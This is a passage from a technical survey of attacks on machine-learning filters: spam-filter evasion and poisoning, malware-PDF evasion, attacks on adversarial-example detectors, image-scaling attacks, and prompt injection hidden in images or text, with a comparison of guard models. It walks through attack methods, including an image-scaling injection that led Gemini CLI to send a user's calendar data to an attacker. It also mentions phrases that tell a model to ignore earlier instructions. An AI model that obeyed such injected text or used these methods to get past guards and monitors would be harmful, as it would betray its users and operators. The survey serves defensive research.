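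A spammer without complete knowledge of the filter has to learn about it by testing it. In *Adversarial Learning*, a companion study, Lowd and Meek ask how much testing is necessary, and call this the adversarial classifier reverse engineering problem. The attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, can query the filter on any other message, and wants a passing message that differs as little as possible from the spam. The problem counts as solvable within a factor k if the attacker can always find a passing message whose difference from the spam is at most k times the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

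For filters that add up weights, they proved that if features can take any value, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired by changing only the feature that gives the most effect for its cost. If each feature is simply present or absent, as words are, the attacker can always get within a factor of two of the minimum. The proof starts from the passing message and looks for changes that the attacker can drop, or pairs of changes that a single new one can replace. When neither is possible, the cost is less than twice the minimum. The attacker never has to reconstruct the weights. Like the later proof by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, these results assume that the filter stays fixed during the queries, so retraining undermines them.

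### Changing a file without breaking it

A spammer can easily add a word to an email because the message still works afterwards, and adding the word also changes the message's features. With a program or PDF that carries malicious code, an attacker can calculate which feature values would get past a classifier without knowing how to make a file that has them. Such a file may not exist, or may no longer run the malicious code. Pierazzi and colleagues address this problem by defining constraints on how real objects can be altered, such as preserving what an Android app does.

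PDF files became the most studied case, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019). They were the most dangerous way of hiding malware in documents between 2010 and 2014, so researchers built many detectors for them, and their structure is easy to modify. Even so, several early evasion studies altered only the features extracted from a file, not the file itself. They also assumed that an attacker could add content to a file but not remove any, because removal would probably break the malicious code.

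In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) modified real files to evade PDFrate, the structure-based detector that Carmony and colleagues had found hard to fool with parsing tricks, and Hidost, which checks a file for 6,087 structural elements. Their software made random changes to a malicious PDF, borrowing parts from three harmless ones. It opened each new version with Adobe Reader in a virtual machine to check that it still made the same network requests as the original. It dropped versions that didn't, kept those the detector scored as least suspicious, and repeated the process until one evaded the detector.

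The software found working versions of all 500 malicious files that evaded PDFrate, and did the same for Hidost. On one desktop computer, this took about 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 for Hidost. Xu and colleagues had started with 10,980 files and discarded most of them, mainly because the malicious behaviour did not show up in their test environment. They see no reason why this should have made the remaining files easier to disguise.

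In one case, adding pages to a file lowered its PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5. This changed 25 features, the most important being the number of fonts, which rose from 0 to 70. Malware authors seldom put text in their files, so the detector had learned that a PDF without fonts is suspicious. That held in the training examples, but a lack of fonts is not what makes a PDF dangerous. PDFrate also counted a keyword that marks JavaScript, but Reader runs the script without it, so there was also a small mismatch between how the two programs parse files.

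Hidost's developers had reported that their most aggressive attack, which only added features, succeeded for 0.025% of malicious files. Of the 2,859 working versions that passed Hidost in Xu and colleagues' experiment, 761 only added features, 21 only removed them and the rest did both. A test on features alone can therefore underestimate an attacker who can also delete parts of a file. It can also overestimate an attacker if no working file has the required features.

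Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the detector's exact score for any file. This was realistic for PDFrate, which *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* describes as an online service that returned a score for every file a user submitted. Hiding the score would make the search harder, but *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports a 100% success rate against the same two detectors with more limited feedback. An attacker can also develop evasive files against a different detector. For 388 of the 500 files, the versions that passed Hidost also passed PDFrate, while the versions that passed PDFrate also passed Hidost for only two files.

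Xu and colleagues conclude that a robust detector needs features that an attacker cannot change without disrupting the malicious behaviour. They are wary of retraining on the files that got through, because it is expensive and lets the attacker influence what the detector learns.

### Poisoning a filter's training data

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this risk on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads that scores each word separately and then combines the scores. They considered an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on all incoming mail. An attacker sends it spam full of ordinary words. The spam carries the correct label, but retraining on it raises the spam score of every word it contains, so the filter starts to block legitimate mail. Defending against good-word attacks by retraining on spam that contains good words also raises the spam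 scores of ordinary words, so it has a milder form of the same side effect.

The dictionary attack used either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 10,000 training messages, 101 attack emails, or about 1% of the total, were enough to make the filter useless to most people. But the attack emails were extremely long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail, which a defender could notice.

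The aim is to annoy users until they switch the filter off and see the spam. A focused attack instead makes the filter block one particular message. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a contractor tries to keep rival bids from reaching a customer by sending the customer spam that contains the names of the competing companies, their products and their staff. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in each target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. There were only 20 targets, so the percentage is rough.

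As a defence, the researchers trained small filters with and without each new message, and rejected the message if including it caused many more errors. In a first test, this caught every dictionary attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against focused attacks, because they affect a future message that the defender does not yet have to test with. The researchers also tried resetting the thresholds after retraining, reasoning that poisoned examples raise the scores of both spam and legitimate mail and may leave their ranking intact. This helped against some attacks.

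### Three questions about an attack

Good-word attacks and poisoning both exploit how a filter learns, but they need different kinds of access and cause different kinds of harm. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that separates them along three axes. They revised it in 2010.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes the filter's training by controlling some of its training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and exploits mistakes the filter already makes. The second axis is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the filter, while an availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by causing false alarms. The third axis is specificity, which ranges from a targeted attack on one input to an indiscriminate attack that succeeds with any error in a broad class.

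| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Training the filter to pass a spam campaign that will come later | Poisoning SpamBayes so that it blocks legitimate mail |
| Exploratory | Adding good words; altering a malicious PDF until it passes | Forging someone's address on spam so that replies flood their inbox |

The good-word attack is exploratory because the spammer doesn't touch the training data, and it violates integrity because it lets spam through. It may be targeted or indiscriminate, depending on whether the spammer needs one particular message to get through. The SpamBayes attacks are causative and violate availability. The dictionary attack is indiscriminate and the focused attack is targeted.

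As an example of a causative integrity attack, Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends an innocent message made of the same words in a different order. A filter that ignores word order cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns that the innocent message is legitimate, it will also pass the spam. The spammer must make sure the filter retrains before the campaign starts. The attack is also harder with words that strongly indicate spam.

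The axes also help a defender choose a response. Against exploratory attacks, a mail provider can withhold feedback that tells a spammer which messages arrived, such as bounce messages and the loading of remote images. Against causative attacks, it can screen its training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added a third kind of violation, privacy, for attackers who use a filter's responses to infer confidential information about its training data. They also observe that in practice spammers tend to use exploratory attacks on integrity, which is evasion in its usual sense.

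In all of these examples, the filter is the learning system. In the 2006 version, "attack" means an attempt on the learner, and "intrusion" means an attempt on the computer system that the learner protects. That works when the protected system is a web server or a person reading email. In the purchasing department, the filter protects a second learning system, the language model. If the supplier's passage gets through, it is an exploratory integrity attack on the filter. What happens when the model follows the passage is harder to classify, because a model that writes summaries cannot have a miss in the sense that a filter can. The scheme can describe each system separately, but it has no category for an attack that must succeed against both, or for one that passes the filter and then fails on the model. Later taxonomies, including one from NIST, the US standards institute, have had to add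 categories for attacks on language models.

### Padding for language models

Spammers still add good words, though they now often hide them from the reader. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), by the email security company Barracuda, describes a campaign of more than a million phishing emails since April, offering rewards and gift cards that were about to expire. The messages contained invisible stories and project notes, full of words such as "puppy", "training" and "book". Barracuda traces the method to the old practice of diluting suspicious words, and believes the senders also want to mislead filters that use language models. Generative AI can write different padding for every message, so a defender cannot block the campaign by recognising one text.

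Text that the filter receives but the recipient never sees is an insertion, in the terms that Ptacek and Newsham used for network monitors. Barracuda recommends that filters compare the text a person would see with the source of the message. That would deal with invisible padding, but a spammer could still put good words in plain view, as in 2005, and accept a stranger-looking email.

Treating every hidden element as malicious would cause false alarms. Microsoft (2026) wrote a rule to detect invisible characters while looking for hidden prompt injections in email. The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales triggered the first version because they legitimately contain such characters. After tuning, the rule mostly caught finance-themed phishing messages that used the characters to get past filters, rather than prompt injections. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco's security research group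 Talos, also reports that hidden irrelevant text is widespread in malicious email.

None of this establishes how well padding works against a language model. Barracuda's million messages are only those it detected, and it gives no success rate. A language model does not add up fixed word weights, so the 42-word figure and the other numbers from the Hotmail experiments do not apply to it. Padding could affect how the model interprets an email's purpose, but an invisible love story in a health insurance notice is also a reason for suspicion.

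*Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, a May 2026 article by Bertiger and Wescott for the email security company Sublime Security, describes two such messages. One was a fake cloud storage renewal with the text of a real Adidas newsletter hidden inside, and the other was a fake health insurance notice containing a passage from a romance novel. Bertiger and Wescott count this as prompt injection, although the hidden text gives the model no instructions and works, if at all, like the good words of 2005. Sublime's system caught both. It flagged the first for signs such as brand impersonation, suspicious links and a first-time sender, and its language-model analyst identified the irrelevant story in the second as an attempt at evasion.

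Bertiger and Wescott think that padding could change the verdict if the hidden text were rich enough and the other signs of fraud weak enough. Wescott told IT Brew, a technology news site, that he had come across a few dozen different cases in the week of the interview and that "we did not see it work."

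## Detectors and preprocessing steps in front of image classifiers

Spam filters and PDF detectors measure features that people defined, such as words or fonts, while neural networks that classify images work from the pixels themselves. In the early 2010s, researchers found that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make such a network give the wrong answer. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples. The networks proved hard to repair. Rejecting altered images looked easier, so many researchers put a detector in front of the network to act as an input filter.

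### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They call x′ an adversarial example if it is close to an ordinary image x but the network gives it a different label. They measure closeness with L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. Another common measure, L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel.

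Their attack picks a wrong label and adjusts the pixels step by step to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the change small. The second, ℓ, falls as the network's score for the wrong label rises above its scores for the others, and the constant c balances the two terms. The attacker needs the network's internal values to calculate which way to change each pixel.

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a detector, and the second knows everything about it. The third knows how the defender built the detector but has no copy of it, and practises on a substitute trained on different data.

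Many of the detectors had seemed effective because their developers tested them only against weak attacks. One detector, which examined the network's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple methods. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, it caught 81% while flagging 28% of clean images, even though the attacker was not trying to evade it. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed.

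An attacker with full knowledge can add a penalty, ℓ₂, that reaches zero when the detector accepts the image:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′))

This approach combines both conditions for a successful attack, passing the filter and misleading the model, in one calculation. Every detector failed against some version of it. The table shows five of the detectors, tested on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

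| How the detector works | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Second network trained to recognise adversarial examples | Caught 98% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false alarms | All attacks on MNIST succeeded, with changes about 10% larger |
| Second network examining inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Attacks succeeded, with changes 34% larger |
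| Comparison with typical training images | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Attacks on MNIST succeeded, with changes 86% larger |
| Running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeeded, with changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image first | Undid 80% of the smallest attacks | Attacks succeeded with no larger changes |

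The random method was the most effective defence, though the CIFAR-10 photographs altered to evade it still looked unchanged to a person. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it with full knowledge failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Their formula suited the attack's search method badly, and after they rewrote it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly reported that the detector was fairly robust.

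Another detector relied on an incidental feature of the data, much as PDFrate relied on the number of fonts. It looked for unusual activity in directions where ordinary images hardly vary. In MNIST, those directions mostly correspond to the border pixels, which are almost always zero because each digit is centred in a larger frame. Typical attacks changed the border slightly, which the detector could pick up. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

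The attack also worked without a copy of the detector. Carlini and Wagner trained two versions of the inner-layer detector on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. On MNIST, 84% of the resulting images also got past the other version, and 98% did when they allowed 28% larger changes to the images.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends that developers test detectors with strong attacks, show that attackers who know the defence also fail, and use more datasets than MNIST. Developers should also report how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of clean images, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it raises false alarms. An accuracy of 60% may be valuable if there are no false alarms, but worthless if the detector flags almost everything.

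The errors made in testing these ten detectors have since recurred. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a later defence that processes an image before classifying it. The code that evaluated Sabre gave the attack a rough estimate of how each pixel affects the processing step's output, although the exact values were available. Changing one line to use the exact values reduced accuracy under attack to below 5% on MNIST, and a longer attack reduced it to zero.

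Preprocessing can make a network that is already fairly robust more so. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) put a preprocessing step in front of networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. At the main attack strength, accuracy under attack rose by at least 5.5%, including against an attack designed for that step. The gain is modest, and most of the robustness still comes from the training.

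### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust to changes of size e can be used to build a classifier that needs no detector and is robust to changes of size e/2, although running that classifier would take an impractical amount of computation. Noticing that something is wrong with an image seems easier than working out its correct label, but this proof limits how much easier it can be.

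Tramèr defines robustness for the detector and classifier together, as one system that either labels or rejects each image. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance e if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within e of x. Requiring a correct label for x rules out a system that rejects everything.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most e/2 and submits the result, z. The new classifier runs the original system on z and returns its label. If the system rejects z, the classifier searches all images within e/2 of z for one the system accepts and returns the system's label for that image.

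The search always finds something, because the clean image x lies within e/2 of z and the system accepts it. Whatever image w the search finds, its distance from x is at most

d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e

The system never mislabels an accepted image within distance e of x, so its label for w is correct even if w is not x. If the system accepts z straight away, its label for z is also correct, because z is within e of x too.

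This holds for every image on which the original system is robust, so the new classifier is robust at e/2 on at least as large a share of images as the original system was at e. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The drawback is that the new classifier has to search for a nearby image that the detector accepts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to search over, and the problem is intractable when the detector is a neural network.

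Nobody could run this classifier, so its practical use is to check published claims. One detector's developers claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks of L2 size up to 2.9. If that were true, the construction would give a classifier with 75% accuracy against attacks of size 1.45, compared with about 30% for the best known classifier. Either the detector implied a huge unreported advance in classification, or the claim was wrong. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found claims of this kind for 12 of them. Later researchers broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks.

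Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, but testing against attackers who adapt did not always help. One team tested its detector against such attackers on MNIST and reported that it missed at most 5% of attacks at a false alarm rate of up to 20%. The team had allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could use changes that large to turn one digit into another, so the team's attacks must have been too weak.

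The theorem does not prove that robust detectors are impossible. Human vision suggests that robust classification is possible, and Tramèr also proves the converse, that a robust enough classifier gives a robust detector. The detector rejects any image within e/2 of one that the classifier labels differently, though it also rejects some clean images. Enormous amounts of computation might also make classifiers more robust. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely with current methods, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no more data than the original detector did.

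Detectors can withstand attacks twice as large as classifiers can at similar accuracy, and results with mathematical guarantees closely match this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, while the best comparable detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% against changes of up to 8/255.

The proof adds two distances together, so it requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual way of measuring patches violates it, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who sticks a conspicuous patch on an image. The proof also doesn't limit a detector that only has to catch careless attackers. The result can't be applied directly to spam filters, because a spammer can rewrite a whole message instead of making small changes.

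### How shrinking an image can change it

Many image classifiers accept only one size of input, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks larger images first. Developers added this step for convenience and seldom thought of it as part of the system's security. But a person or a filter may examine the full-size image, while the classifier receives the small one.

The grid below is an invented 6 by 6 pixel image, where 0 is black and 255 is white. It is light grey except for four black pixels.

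| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **2** | 200 | **0** | 200 | 200 | **0** | 200 |
| **3** | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **4** | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **5** | 200 | **0** | 200 | 200 | **0** | 200 |
| **6** | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Suppose a 6-by-6 light grey image has a black pixel at the centre of each 3-by-3 block, and software reduces it to 2 by 2 pixels by nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies one pixel from each block and ignores the rest. If it copies the centre pixels, the reduced image is solid black. Changing any of the other 32 pixels would not affect the result.

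Other methods average several pixels, but often still too few. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a bound for the share of pixels that a method uses. If a square image shrinks by a factor of β along each side, and the method looks at a window σ pixels wide for each new pixel, the share is at most

(σ / β)²

For the grid, this share is (1/3)², or 4 of 36 pixels. Bilinear scaling, a common default, had a window of 2 in two of the three software libraries examined. With that window, shrinking a picture from 2,240 pixels across to 224 uses at most 4% of its pixels. An attacker can reduce the share further by submitting a larger picture.

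Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, had already shown how to exploit this automatically. They calculated the smallest change to one picture that would make it look like another when scaled down. In their main example, a picture that looks like a sheep becomes a wolf when scaled down, and the classifier correctly labels the wolf. As with the file scanners that misread archives, the protected system works properly on the data it receives. The attack therefore doesn't depend on which classifier follows, and would succeed even against one immune to adversarial examples.

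The attacker must know the scaling method and the final size, but Xiao and colleagues could infer both from the responses of commercial services. Testing the likely combinations for a service took about 150 pictures and up to several minutes. They then altered 935 pictures of other things so that each would look like a sheep after scaling. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one a sheep or goat. Among the descriptions Microsoft Azure returned, the tags included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the pictures.

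Hiding one picture inside another so that it appears when the image is shrunk helps an attacker only if someone examines the full-size version. Otherwise the attacker could submit the hidden picture directly. Xiao and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where a harmless-looking picture might pass the check and then turn into an advertisement for illegal drugs when a phone's browser shrinks it. They reported no such case, but their tests on web browsers showed that pictures can change in this way when a page displays them at a smaller size.

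### Repairing the scaling step

Xiao and colleagues suggested refusing pictures of the wrong size, which would be impractical for most websites, or removing random rows and columns before scaling. They also proposed comparing the picture's colours before and after scaling. In the sheep example, the colour similarity was 0.96 for an unaltered picture and 0.50 for the altered one.

Quiring and colleagues preferred scaling methods that remove the cause. Area scaling averages every pixel in a block with equal weight. In the grid, each block contains eight pixels of 200 and one of 0, so its average is about 178 and the reduced picture stays light grey. The Pillow library's bilinear and bicubic methods also resisted attack because they widen their window as the picture shrinks more. In a study of 36 people, participants always noticed the hidden picture in attacks on these Pillow methods. With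 OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attacks went unnoticed once the picture shrank by more than a factor of five.

Systems that need to keep a vulnerable image-scaling method can first apply a filter that replaces each pixel the method will use with the median of the pixels in a window around it, excluding other pixels the method will use. An attacker must change about half of the pixels in the window to control the median, which makes the alteration noticeable. The filter stopped all existing attacks, restored the original label for at least 99.6% of altered images, and left the labels of about 99% of unaltered images unchanged.

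They also attacked their own repairs. Pictures altered specifically for area scaling got the attacker's label every time, but they no longer looked like the originals. An attacker can therefore still control the small picture, but the reviewer will see much the same thing as the classifier, which is enough protection if there is a reviewer. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about antialiasing, which smooths a picture before shrinking it. Antialiasing removed the threat as the paper defined it and reduced performance by only a couple of percent.

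Quiring and colleagues call this a rare success in defending machine learning, and attribute it to scaling being simpler than a neural network. Detection works better here, seemingly for the same reason. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report that they can reliably detect attacks that replace the whole downscaled image, even when the attacker knows the detection method.

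Repairing the scaling step leaves the classifier fragile. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) describes an attack that exploits weaknesses in the scaling, the scaling defence and the classifier together, and finds most of the defences ineffective against it. This is consistent with the earlier tests, which required the attacker to replace the whole picture with another. A defence can prevent that replacement without preventing the small changes an adversarial example needs.

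### Misjudging an attack by leaving out the preprocessing

Researchers usually test adversarial examples on a classifier alone, but a real service may resize, crop or compress a picture first. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied attackers who can submit pictures and receive only a label. Adding one preprocessing step made the best attacks up to seven times less effective.

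Preprocessing removes many changes to a picture. If an attacker changes only pixels that preprocessing discards, the classifier receives the same picture as before, and the attacker has wasted a query. An attacker who knows the preprocessing step can avoid such changes. Sitawarin and colleagues designed attacks for known steps, which outperformed attacks that ignored preprocessing, and developed a way to find out which steps a service uses. Testing an existing attack on the classifier alone can therefore make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. Testing it on the whole service can make the service look safer than it is, because an attack designed for the service's preprocessing may work better.

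*MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that decide where to click on a computer screen. Against one model, OS-Atlas, the attack succeeded 75.07% of the time. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the success rate to below 21%, but also reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered screens from 84.20% to about 80%. The attack was not designed to get past either step, and *MissClick* warns that the result does not show that they would work against an attack that was. In Carlini and Wagner's test, blurring had also looked useful until they included it in the attack.

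### Hidden instructions in pictures

Language models that read images can follow text that appears in them, so an attacker can give them instructions and no longer needs to cause a wrong label. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions when the software shrinks them. The attack worked on several products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI agent service.

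In the most serious demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini model. The model followed the hidden text and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. This was possible because the tool showed no preview of the reduced picture, and the default configuration for connecting it to Zapier, a service that links applications, approved every action without asking the user. Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, displayed the picture only at full size.

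Trail of Bits advises against relying on a choice of scaling method, because attackers can target many methods and implementations differ between libraries. Quiring and colleagues are more optimistic and recommend area scaling, but they tested a different task, hiding one photograph inside another. A hidden instruction only has to be legible after the image is shrunk, and a dark area of a suitable picture may have enough room for it. Neither set of tests establishes how well area scaling would protect against hidden text.

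Zeeshan and Satti (2025) later made the attack more adaptable in *Chameleon*, using feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash to adjust their images. They report a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) notes that most tests of instructions hidden in images use a single image size. It instead tests whether a model recovers an instruction from the resized version of an image but not from the original.

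The simplest remedy Trail of Bits recommends is to limit the size of uploads and not shrink images. If a product must shrink them, the company recommends showing the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools. It considers it more important to make the model ask the user before any sensitive action that text in an image could trigger. In the calendar demonstration, this would have let the user refuse even though the image looked harmless.

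## Guard models in front of language models: how they work and how often they err

An attacker who hides an instruction in a picture relies on how software shrinks images. An attacker using plain text needs no such weakness, because developers usually combine their own instructions and outside text, such as a supplier's offer, in one prompt. David C notes in an article for the NCSC that the model enforces no security boundary between the two.

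Harmful text need not look unusual. The network and file attacks of earlier decades often involved malformed data, such as overlapping packets or false file lengths, which a strict parser could reject. A sentence asking the reader to favour one supplier is well formed, and would be legitimate in an email from the head of purchasing, so a filter has to judge what the text means and whether it belongs there. A successful attack is also more serious when the model has access to other software than when it only writes text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that with such access the same attack can become a command to read, write or send something.

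### Word lists and databases of known attacks

The filter that needs the least computation searches the text for suspicious words and patterns. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that look for known phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and turn the matches into a threat score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the prompt or removes the suspicious part. This takes almost no time, but an attacker can evade the filter by choosing other words.

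*pikit* (2026), a toolkit for studying prompt injection, tested a pattern detector on 315 texts containing attacks and 315 harmless ones. The detector flagged none of them. Two other simple detectors, which looked for unusual length and repetition, caught 11% and 18% of the attacks with no false alarms.

A filter that uses somewhat more compute converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares it with the embeddings of known attacks. It can detect reworded attacks but is less reliable against attacks unlike any in its database.

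### Prompt Guard and Llama Guard

Developers can also fine-tune a general language model, which means training it further on labelled examples. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes two classifiers of this kind, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each labels text benign or malicious and reads up to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, at a time, so operators have to split longer documents into segments. Checking one segment on a data-centre graphics processor takes 92.4 milliseconds with the larger model and 19.3 with the smaller.

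Prompt Guard 2 labels text malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful. A supplier's polite request for a favourable summary may therefore fall outside the definition if it doesn't mention earlier instructions.

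Llama Guard, by contrast, looks for harmful content. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the current version has 12 billion parameters, reads text and images, and runs on a single graphics processor. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, names one or more of 14 categories, such as violent crimes, hate or false information about elections. None of the categories is prompt injection, so the supplier's passage could pass even if Llama Guard made no error. Llama Guard 4 is also a language model that may follow injected instructions, and Meta refers developers to Prompt Guard to detect them.

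Operators can use Llama Guard to check prompts, the model's answers or both. Checking prompts stops unsafe content early, while checking answers gives the model a chance to respond safely to a risky request. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more unsafe answers but also led to more refusals.

### Asking a language model to judge

Llama Guard learns its categories in training, so changing them substantially requires retraining. Newer guards can take the policy as part of their input. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, published in August 2026, describes a guard with 3 billion parameters that answers a yes-or-no question written by the operator, such as whether a text promotes violence. The software computes a score between 0 and 1 from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", so the operator can also choose a threshold.

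An operator can instead give written criteria to a general-purpose model and ask it for a verdict, perhaps with reasons. This requires another full run of a language model, which Jaiswal and colleagues say could double the response time. Some guards offer both approaches. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a family of guards that can write an analysis for auditors or return only a classification in 45 to 57 milliseconds.

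| Filter | Reads | Returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or pattern list | The characters of the text | A match or a threat score | Almost none |
| Database of known attacks | An embedding of the text | Similarity to known attacks | A moderate delay |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Up to 512 tokens | Benign or malicious | 19 or 92 milliseconds per segment |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text and images | Safe or unsafe, with categories | A 12-billion-parameter model on one processor |
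| Shieldstral | Text or images, and the operator's question | A score from 0 to 1 | A 3-billion-parameter model on one processor with 16 GB of memory |
| General model as judge | The text and written criteria | A verdict, with or without reasons | Another full model run |

Jaiswal and colleagues tested several of these methods on small open models, using 74 attack prompts for each combination of model and defence. With a word filter, about 42% of the attacks on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded, the worst result in the test. The database of known attacks did better, and a second model acting as judge did best, reducing successful attacks to zero for two models. The judge had the advantage of seeing the model's answer as well as the prompt, so the test doesn't show how well it would have worked as an input filter.

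### Comparing guards by recall and F1

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a filter catches. Precision is the share of blocked inputs that really are harmful. Researchers often combine the two in a single figure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter has an F1 of 1. If a filter catches 95% of attacks but half of what it blocks is harmless, its F1 is about 0.66.

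Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* and the documentation around it still list Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 as current, but newer guards score higher. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports average F1 scores on text of 84.9% for both Shieldstral and OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, 84.0% for Qwen3Guard-8B and 69.1% for Llama Guard 4. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of harm, and Meta doesn't compare Llama Guard with competitors because they follow different safety policies. Even in Meta's own tests on English answers, Llama Guard 4 caught only 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones.

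A small model can be a better filter than a larger one. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared detectors of prompt injection in web pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model, had F1 scores between 84% and 87% when prompted to judge the pages, with false alarm rates of about 4% to 5%. A trained detector with only 0.8 billion parameters had an F1 score of 98% on the raw code of the pages and about 93% on two simplified versions. Its training for this task probably helped.

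*BrowseSafe++* also tested whether models avoid following attacks they can recognise. In 74% of the cases where one of the 15 models followed an injected instruction during a task, the same model flagged that instruction as an attack when asked separately. This supports checking the input in a separate step, even with the same model.

### PIDS-Bench: seven detectors and two kinds of error

A detector can have a high F1 score on a standard test set and still have a high rate of false alarms on unusual but harmless text. Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to measure this. They collected 35,000 prompts, slightly more than half of them attacks, and reserved 3,918 for testing. They kept all variants of an original prompt in the same part of the data, so that no detector could train on a paraphrase of a test prompt. Five further sets test particular weaknesses. All the sets are frozen, and anyone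 can use the published checksums to detect later changes.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors. One adds up weights for words and pairs of words, much like the spam filters of 2005. The other two are fine-tuned versions of the small language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. Shire and Kim also tested two ready-made injection detectors, ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI, and two guards with broader aims, Prompt Guard 2 and the small Llama Guard 3-1B. They fixed the thresholds before running the special tests.

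For one of those tests, Shire and Kim took 872 harmless prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, choosing ones that mention security, system prompts or similar topics. The table gives results at each detector's standard setting. For the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, the results are averages over five training runs.

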